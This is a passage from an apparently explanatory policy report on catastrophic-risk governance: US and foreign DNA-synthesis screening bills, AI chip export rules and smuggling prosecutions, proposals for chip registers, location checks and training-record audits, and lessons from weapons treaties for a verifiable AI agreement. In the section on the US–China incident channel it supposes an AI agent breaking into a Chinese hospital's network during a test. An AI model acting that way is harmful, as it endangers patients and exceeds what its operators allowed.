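House members introduced a companion proposal with a similar aim, H.R. 10197, on 31 August 2026, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). A narrower House bill, described in Congress Docket's *H.R. 3029*, would expand NIST's research on measurements and standards for biotechnology risks. It would give regulators better tests but would not require suppliers to use them.

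Congress had passed neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 10197 by 12 November 2026. Unless it acts before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both bills will lapse and their supporters would have to reintroduce them. NTI is already aiming for early in the next Congress. It wants the sponsors to merge the bills into one that also covers resellers, makers of benchtop machines and American companies' foreign sales. Commerce would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years, twice as often as the November policy requires.

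California legislators proposed similar duties for suppliers within the state in Assembly Bill 1864, which might get around a slow Congress. Gammack welcomes the attempt but warns that state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid, since a customer can order from a company in another state. This is less of a problem for the three state laws on frontier AI because a handful of developers sell the same models everywhere. DNA suppliers are more numerous, and a small one could do without Californian customers.

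### Rules in other countries

Customers can also order from abroad, so a US statute would leave a gap unless other countries adopted similar rules. Hopkins identifies initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, but they differ in legal force.

Britain's 2024 guidance asks suppliers to screen orders and customers to choose suppliers that do, but it sets no penalties for either. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers throughout the EU to screen for sequences of concern and check that customers have a legitimate need. The European Parliament and the Council must agree on the text before it can take effect. As an EU regulation, it would also cover privately funded laboratories, which the American funding condition does not.

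China has controlled some purchases since its Biosecurity Law took effect in April 2021. Buyers must register equipment and biological materials that appear on an official list so that the authorities can trace them, and private individuals may not buy or possess listed items. But the law has no general requirement that DNA suppliers compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. A Chinese supplier may still screen orders to satisfy customers abroad.

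Hopkins suggests that access to the US market could spread screening faster than diplomacy could. A foreign company that wants American customers would need certification, and it might find it simpler to screen all its customers, as the German supplier did for its grant-funded buyers. A company with only local customers would not have this incentive. The incentive would also weaken if the EU, China and the United States adopted incompatible standards, because suppliers would have to pay for several certifications. Hopkins therefore recommends aligning the American requirements with ISO standards.

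*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a plan from the funder Sentinel Bio, sets a goal that more than 80 per cent of companies providing synthetic DNA or benchtop machines will screen both orders and customers by 2030. Another goal is for 90 per cent of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. With about 200 suppliers, the first goal means that more than 160 would screen. That share is well above the 50 to 60 per cent at which protection improves quickly in IFP's model.

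The same plan asks governments to keep malicious buyers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. Certification makes this difficult because universities need to know which suppliers they may use, and a public list of certified companies also reveals which companies aren't certified. Officials can keep individual test results secret, but malicious buyers would be much less certain if nearly every supplier had to be certified.

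Even complete coverage would not stop every attempt to make a pathogen. Gronvall points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and that screening cannot prevent a natural pandemic. She would also spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help whether an outbreak began in a laboratory, in an attack or in the wild.

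## Controlling AI chips and checking how they are used

Advanced AI chips have far fewer sources than synthetic DNA. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A thief could grow more plague bacteria from a stolen sample or copy a model's stolen weights, but could not use a stolen chip to make more chips.

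Large clusters are also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, and the electricity company knows where that power is delivered. But a few hundred chips use no more power than a big office building, and a crate of them looks like any other computer hardware. Governments can find the biggest clusters more easily than they can follow individual chips.

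### An export licence from classification to penalty

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau behind the suspension of Fable 5, also decides who may receive advanced American chips. An exporter starts by classifying the product. BIS measures a chip's total processing performance (TPP), roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the most tightly controlled category.

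Manufacturers design products around such limits. The first controls, from October 2022, also depended on how fast chips exchanged data with each other, and Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the test a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

The exporter then checks the destination and the buyer. The buyer's headquarters matter as well as its address, so a Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary counts as Chinese. Companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, face extra restrictions. In September 2025, BIS extended these restrictions to firms at least half owned by companies on the list, then suspended the change until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

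The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips in China. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each batch before export. The laboratory can confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims, but it cannot determine who will eventually use them.

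BIS and other agencies then decide whether to grant the licence. After delivery, an official may visit the buyer to check that the chips are there. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For a trader with a 20 per cent profit margin, smuggling loses money on average if the chance of paying twice the transaction's value exceeds one in ten. In July 2025, Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

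### The rules at the end of 2026

The arrangement described below results from the January rule on the H200 and a broader rule of 19 November. The details of the November rule come from National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

| Who would receive or use the chips | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A buyer in China or Macau | Case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, if the exporter meets the conditions; otherwise BIS presumes refusal |
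| A Chinese-headquartered company in another country | BIS presumes refusal |
| A buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, unless the buyer has US headquarters and the exporter files monthly reports |
| A buyer in the United Arab Emirates | Licence needed, unless only pre-approved companies take part |
| A data centre anywhere that gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP | Licence needed, except for computing used only to recommend products or content |

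The limit of 12 million TPP is the capacity of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip completed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they would take just over a year to reach the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The limit is therefore far too low for training a frontier model quickly, but high enough for small customers. Data centres that share work across several sites must add their capacity together.

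The November rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre needs a licence if it later begins to supply a Chinese company above the limit, and centres that already did so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced checks on chip designers for chip factories to follow, and the November rule tightens them. Holland & Knight warn that chip designers in Israel, an American ally, will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

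BIS may have exceeded its authority by restricting remote access to AI chips, since it had treated cloud computing as outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS also supported a bill to give it power over remote access. A challenger could cite that support as evidence that BIS lacked the power. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these rentals, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks as retroactive. But companies have limited scope to challenge export decisions in court, as Anthropic discovered.

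Selling chips to China requires permission from Beijing as well as Washington. The US approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, but Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of domestic chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since 600,000 chips at $25,000 each would cost $15 billion.

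Congress may tighten the rules further. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. They had not yet become law. The Match Act would compel allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the original House text of the AI Overwatch Act would require the Commerce Department to warn Congress 30 days before granting certain licences, and would let Congress stop a sale in that time by joint resolution. A president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would normally need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to stop a sale that the president wanted.

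### How much smuggling there is

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion in technology to China. One of them, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The company's co-founder has not pleaded guilty, the third defendant is a fugitive, and the company does not face charges. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports the allegation that Sun and another broker staged thousands of dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection after the real ones had gone to China.

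Another indictment accuses Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company, of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors say he named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, to which exports did not then need licences, but sent the servers on to China. In September, Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

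Prosecutions reveal only the smuggling that investigators find. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Figures from the indictments allow a rough check of the low end. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), one of Lui's alleged orders was for 27 H100 servers costing about $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each. Such servers usually hold eight chips. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that at least $510 million in servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At Lui's price, those servers would have contained about 14,000 chips. Newer servers cost more, so the true number may be lower, but one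 scheme of this size makes 10,000 a year look too low for 2025.

Renting access to chips is a separate route, and it was legal or at least tolerated until November. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that IFP estimates remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. The claim does not establish whether the companies smuggled or rented the chips.

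BIS has few people to investigate any of this. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million. Nvidia's licensed sales to China later brought in about that much each week. Grunewald and Fist counted a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Under the November rule, BIS must also review licences for five more countries and the Emirates, and for data centres worldwide. Investigations face other constraints besides staffing, since WilmerHale mentions reports that the Commerce Department paused one into suspected chip smuggling.

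### Whether the controls slow anyone down

Chinese developers have described the controls as a constraint. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Chinese buyers also pay smugglers and rent computers thousands of kilometres away, which they would have little reason to do if domestic chips were as good and plentiful. Even when some chips get through, the controls make computing scarcer and more expensive. A developer can train one large model on smuggled chips and still lack the capacity to run dozens of experiments or serve millions of users.

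The argument against controls is that they create competitors. A former congressman who voted in 1998 to treat satellites as munitions argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the measure led foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. He sees the same pattern in China, where Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Lost sales also leave American companies with less money for research.

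Huawei's growth is weaker evidence against the controls than it seems. Its shipments rose while US controls were relaxed, with H200 sales approved, and while Beijing was limiting imports to favour domestic suppliers. China would probably have pursued its own chips anyway, though the controls made the effort more urgent. Counting chips also overstates China's progress if each one is less powerful than Nvidia's. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody has measured by how much, and the benefit may shrink as Chinese factories improve.

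Slowing a rival gives the leading developers time, which they can use to improve safeguards or extend their lead, but it does not by itself make anyone's models safer. Several researchers have therefore proposed using chips to check on developers, including American ones.

### A register of chips, with spot checks

A chip register would work like a vehicle register. The manufacturer would enter each chip's identity and first owner, later owners would report sales and disposals, and inspectors would compare the entries with the chips in the racks. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case show why a label is poor proof of identity. A better method is to store a secret key in each chip at the factory. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that only the registered key could have produced.

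Inspectors would have to trust the manufacturer to protect the keys and the owners to report sales honestly. Some chips already contain suitable keys, but a complete register exists only as a design. The monthly reports under the November rule list the product, quantity and end user for certain exports, but not individual chips. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A register could also track sales inside the United States, which need no export licence. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies there had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

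Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. Suppose 2 per cent of a large registered stock is missing. Each randomly chosen chip has a 98 per cent chance of being in place, so the chance that 100 checks find at least one gap is:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

The result is about 87 per cent whether the stock is 100,000 chips or a million. It is much more sensitive to how the inspector works and how much is missing:

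| Inspection | Chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 100 random chips, 2 per cent missing | 87% |
| 149 random chips, 2 per cent missing | 95% |
| 100 random chips, 2 per cent missing, but the inspector mistakes half the dummies for real chips | 63% |
| All eight chips in each of 13 random servers, when 2 per cent of servers have gone | 23% |
| 100 random chips, 0.2 per cent missing | 18% |

The fourth inspection covers 104 chips but amounts to only 13 independent checks, because stealing a server removes all its chips. Small thefts from large stocks are even harder to detect. If 750 chips, enough to reach the limit in the November rule, went missing from a stock of a million, an inspector would need about 4,000 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

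A gap is a reason to investigate rather than proof of smuggling. The owner may have scrapped a faulty chip and forgotten to report it. Most "losses" of select agents likewise turned out to be errors in the records. Inspectors also have to choose the chips themselves and arrive at short notice. The March 2026 committee text of the Chip Security Act mentions only "periodic" audits, and Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows the date can prepare. Rehman admits having no legal experience, but nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

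### Customer checks by cloud providers

A company that rents out chips can check its customers, much as a DNA supplier does. It can verify each customer's identity and ultimate owner, measure how much computing the customer uses, and keep the records. The law already requires these checks for some transactions, although the November rule has been in force for only a few weeks and BIS has not announced a penalty under it.

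The rule puts the first duty on the exporter, who must obtain evidence of the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this evidence, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight. A foreign data centre that withholds the evidence may therefore be unable to buy chips. This lets BIS put pressure on many foreign companies without sending inspectors to them.

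The system relies on ownership documents and on companies that lose revenue when they turn customers away. It can also require a provider to look beyond its direct customer, because the rule covers a customer from another country that is training a model for a Chinese company. A provider that sees only encrypted work cannot easily tell when this is happening. In January 2024, BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those that train large models, but it had not adopted the proposal when the administration changed a year later.

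### Location reporting

A chip can provide evidence of its location without a satellite receiver. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Because no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time sets a maximum distance between them. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the computer. It is therefore not in Hainan, China's southernmost province, which is about 2,000 kilometres away.

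*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, 2024) describes how to check a chip's location by measuring how long it takes to reply to a computer at a known location. The method requires trust in the chip's key and in the computers that measure the delay. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. No reply is also ambiguous, because the chip may be broken, switched off or in a secure facility with no outside connection.

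Location reporting is at the prototype stage. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional location software and demonstrated it privately. But in March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives did not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

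The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because the bill does not require location signals, and the Commerce Department could choose inspections or company statements instead. The department would have up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism, and would have to use techniques that were feasible when the bill became law. If it chose company statements alone, the act would add little to the paperwork that Lui allegedly falsified.

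### Records of what a cluster did

A chip's location does not show whether it is being used to forecast the weather or train a dangerous model. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out. During training, chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change. The developer would keep the training data, the training program and copies of the model saved during training. An inspector would pick a segment of the training between two saved copies, rerun it, and check that the result matched both the second copy and the fingerprint on the chip.

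Repeating only some segments reduces the computing needed for the check. In the earlier example, 20,000 chips ran for 65 days, or 1.3 million chip-days. If the inspector divided that run into 10,000 segments and repeated 100 of them, the work would take 13,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for 13 days. If 2 per cent of the segments were false, the inspector would again have an 87 per cent chance of selecting at least one false segment. The inspector must allow for small differences when comparing results, since the same calculation on two chips does not always give identical results.

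Both sides would have to trust the computers that repeat the work and the part of the chip that stores the fingerprints. The method also depends on a complete register, because records from 20,000 registered chips do not show how another 20,000 unregistered chips were used. The full system is only a design. Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested methods for checking training records on small language models in 2023, but nobody has publicly shown the whole process working on a frontier training run. Some chips on sale can prove which software they started with, which is useful but does not show what the software was later used to train.

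### Security and privacy objections

Any function that lets outsiders query a chip gives attackers something new to exploit. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied having any, and its security chief argued that a built-in remote "kill switch" would be a gift to hackers. This is a strong objection to remote shutdown, since one stolen key might disable computers in hospitals as well as smuggled ones. The objection is weaker against location reporting, which can work without being able to stop the chip or read its data. Publishing the code for outside experts to examine would reduce the remaining risk, though a hardware flaw might be impossible to repair after sale.

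Owners, particularly armed forces and companies that fear sabotage, also have legitimate reasons to keep the location of their clusters secret. A verifier could learn only whether a chip is in its approved country. Military sites without an outside connection could accept physical inspections instead.

Workload records are more sensitive because they could expose a developer's training methods. An inspector could repeat the work inside the developer's building and take away only the result. Illinois lets developers require this of their auditors. For clusters used to answer customers' questions, the records might also include medical or legal conversations. Inspectors could check only how much computing was used and which model ran, but they would then learn little about misuse.

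Tracking could also drive buyers to Chinese chips, especially governments that distrust the United States. Washington could make tracked chips more attractive by granting faster licences for those that report their location. A rival state would still have little reason to believe a record signed with an American company's keys, so an international agreement that relied on such records would need chips, or separate monitoring devices, that both sides could take apart and examine.

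## Making an international agreement verifiable

A state will seldom give up something valuable just because a rival promises to do the same. It also wants a way to verify whether the rival is keeping its promise. Two weapons treaties handle verification very differently. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support office with about four staff, while the Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation of about 500 people that sends inspectors into factories.

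### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or keep biological agents in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A member that suspects another of breaking these rules can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

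The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials doubted this, but the treaty gave them no right to visit the site, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

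Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The 2001 draft would have created an inspectorate and required states to declare facilities such as biodefence and high-containment laboratories. Inspectors would have visited some declared sites at random and investigated suspected breaches. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed because they required consensus. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch a determined violator and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

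The American objection had some force. Hosts would have had notice of the random visits and controlled what visitors saw, so a guilty state might have come away with a clean record. The draft's supporters, including most European governments, answered that a violator would at least have had to choose between declaring a weapons laboratory and risking a visit, or hiding it and risking the discovery of an undeclared site, which would itself be a breach. Export controls on biological equipment were another obstacle, because Iran and China, among others, wanted the protocol to loosen them and Western states refused.

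In 2006, members of the Biological Weapons Convention settled for an Implementation Support Unit in Geneva. It organises meetings, helps states write national laws, and collects the yearly reports in which members describe their laboratories and unusual outbreaks. The unit cannot visit a laboratory or judge whether a report is true. Only about half of the members submit a report in a typical year.

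Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when members of the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group on strengthening it. The group's mandate includes compliance and verification, according to a US government statement in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. The group hoped to finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI verification system for the convention, but he did not explain how it would work. As of early December 2026, members had announced no agreement on inspections. They must hold their next review conference by the end of 2027.

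### Declarations, inspections and challenges

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance in three ways.

Members first declare any weapons and weapons factories, along with civilian plants that handle significant amounts of listed chemicals. The treaty sorts these chemicals into lists by how useful they are for weapons and for industry. Nerve agents such as sarin are on the strictest list. Phosgene, a weapon in the First World War that is now used to make plastics, is on the most lenient. A plant has to declare it only above 30 tonnes a year.

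Inspectors then visit some of the declared plants. For a plant that makes phosgene, they give at least five days' notice and normally stay for one day. They compare the equipment and records with the declaration and look for signs of undeclared nerve agents. The OPCW carries out about 240 such inspections in a normal year, and nearly 5,000 plants are subject to them. If it chose among the plants evenly, it would inspect each one about once every 20 years, but it visits the riskier plants more often.

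Members may leave plants out of their declarations, so any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host must let the team in but may protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or limiting inspectors to rooms they pick at random.

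No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. A government that did would have to accuse another state openly and might reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed and the suspect would look innocent. Because the procedure was never used early on in a few uncontroversial cases, requesting an inspection has become a more serious diplomatic act than the drafters intended.

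The treaty's main achievement is that members destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons under OPCW supervision, with the United States finishing the last of them in July 2023. The system has been much less successful with what states do not declare. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found its government responsible for further attacks, including one with sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Remnants of the programme were still coming to light long after it should have ended. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions in August 2026.

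The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, someone used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from Novichok poisoning. In its statement, Britain blames Russia for the Salisbury attack, for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and for using riot control agents as weapons in Ukraine. Russia denies such accusations. The inspection system is designed to detect the tonnes of nerve agent that an army would need, rather than the few grams that an assassin would need.

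### Why biology is harder to inspect than chemistry

Inspectors can estimate how much product a chemical plant should make from its ingredients and check whether any is missing. Measuring quantities is much less useful in biology because organisms reproduce. A bacterium that divides every half hour would have about a trillion descendants after 20 hours (2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12) if its nutrients lasted, so a state could destroy its whole stock before an inspection and grow a new one from a hidden vial.

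The equipment is ordinary too. A fermenter can grow vaccine ingredients one month and anthrax the next, and staff can sterilise it in between. Around 2000, a Pentagon project called Bacchus built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment to test whether terrorists could do the same.

Inspectors can overcome some of this if they have enough time and power. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave UN inspectors far more access to Iraq than any treaty would. Iraq presented its anthrax plant at Al Hakam as an animal feed factory. The inspectors got much of their decisive evidence from foreign suppliers, whose sales records showed that Iraq had imported dozens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. About 17 tonnes were missing, far more than hospitals could have used. In 1995, four years after inspections began, Iraq admitted that it had produced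 biological weapons.

Inspections can expose commercial secrets in both chemistry and biology, but a biological sample can reveal more. A drug company may have spent years improving a strain of microbe, and anyone who takes a few cells can grow and study it. Chemical inspectors can use instruments that report only whether a listed chemical is present. Biologists could build similar tests for known pathogens, but these would miss unfamiliar ones.

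Even with complete access, inspectors may not be able to tell what a project is for. In September 2001, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to understand the threat. American officials considered this defensive and therefore legal. A foreign inspector who found the device would have had good reason to suspect a weapons programme.

### Which of these problems AI shares

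AI is closer to chemistry while a company is training a frontier model, and closer to biology once the model exists.

| Difficulty in biology | Training a frontier model | Holding or using a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Small quantities matter | No, because training needs thousands of advanced chips | Yes, because one copied file is enough |
| Ordinary equipment will do | Mostly no | Partly; smaller models run on common hardware |
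| Inspection exposes commercial secrets | Yes, especially training methods | Yes, including the weights and users' conversations |
| Legality depends on intent | Only if the treaty bans training for particular purposes | Often, since the same model can repair software or attack it |

A treaty can avoid much of the problem of intent by regulating a procedure. If states agreed that nobody may train a model above a certain size without an outside audit, an inspector would only have to check the model's size and whether the audit took place. This approach suits AI better than biological weapons because some of the feared AI disasters are accidents.

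Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle for AI. A pharmaceutical company's strain is valuable, but a stolen frontier model could also strengthen a rival's armed forces. The checks on chips and training records described in the previous section would reduce what an inspector needs to see, but they are still mostly designs. The OPCW, by contrast, began with tested instruments for detecting chemicals.

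### What states have agreed on AI so far

Summit declarations are the least binding instruments. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to keep talking. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. Apart from the promises companies made in Seoul, the summits' most useful product may be the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence to which 33 countries contributed. States that disagree about the danger are unlikely to accept inspections to prevent it, so a shared assessment can help even though it does not oblige anyone to act.

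In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to summarise research on AI and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern it. Neither body can inspect developers or give orders to states. The panel's work also excludes military AI, where governments distrust each other most.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024. Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU, and others such as Canada and Japan signed later. Signing indicates an intention to join, but a state is bound only after it ratifies. The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It had not received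 enough ratifications by the end of 2025.

The convention aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover defence or most research and development, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. For private companies, a state can apply the convention's rules directly or choose other measures to the same end. Members report to each other on what they have done, but nobody inspects them. A state could therefore comply fully and still let a company train a model that helps people make pathogens, as long as that model remained in research.

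### The US–China channel

The United States and China announced on 25 and 26 September 2026 that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither text defines "incident".

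The first round of the US-China AI dialogue was held in the United States in September, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives 27 November as the date of the second. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

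A channel for the US and China to tell each other about AI incidents would depend on reporting within each country, as Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's network during a test. The company has to notice, tell its government and describe what happened, and an official has to decide that the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing. Both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. They would probably also need to assign technical staff to the work.

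American law does not yet meet the first condition, because no federal statute requires such reports and California's law may not cover an intrusion that injures nobody. Chinese officials could find the intruder long before U.S. officials knew about the intrusion.

They would also have to decide whether to believe Washington's explanation. A government that had launched a deliberate attack could use the same channel to call it an accident. Technical logs might show that the agent had been running a routine test, but sharing them could expose the company's methods and weaknesses. The two governments could agree in advance which records to exchange, such as the time an agent started, its instructions and the addresses it contacted. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 to prevent misunderstandings rather than verify anything, and the AI channel will probably begin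 the same way.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work or who would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

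This promise would be very hard to verify. Only a few lines of secret software may determine whether a system requires an officer's approval, and engineers can change them after an inspector leaves. A state could also claim that an officer is "involved" if he has only ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. States can still benefit from such a promise if it reflects what their own generals want, since few commanders wish to lose control of a war, but it would give neither side much reassurance in a crisis.

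### Two proposals for an AI treaty

Researchers have suggested agreements that go much further. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the main ideas and proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes that an international body certify states rather than companies.

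| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Certification of national regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Developers undergo audits of their models, information security and governance | States adopt and enforce minimum safety rules for civilian AI |
| Trigger | Training compute above an agreed threshold | A state's wish to trade freely with certified states; compute can determine which models its rules cover |
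| Inspector | An international network of AI safety institutes | A new international organisation, which examines each state's rules and how well its regulator enforces them |
| Response to breach | The institutes can pause development if the risk is unacceptable | Certified states refuse imports that rely on uncertified AI, and can withhold chips |
| Hardest question left open | How to enforce a pause in a state that objects | How customs officers can tell which AI went into a product |

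Under the conditional treaty, development could continue as long as the audits found the risks acceptable. Two states that disagree about the danger could both sign, since the one that expects no danger should not expect the audits to lead to a pause. But the treaty would depend on evaluations, and Scholefield and colleagues accept that these cannot certify that a model is safe.

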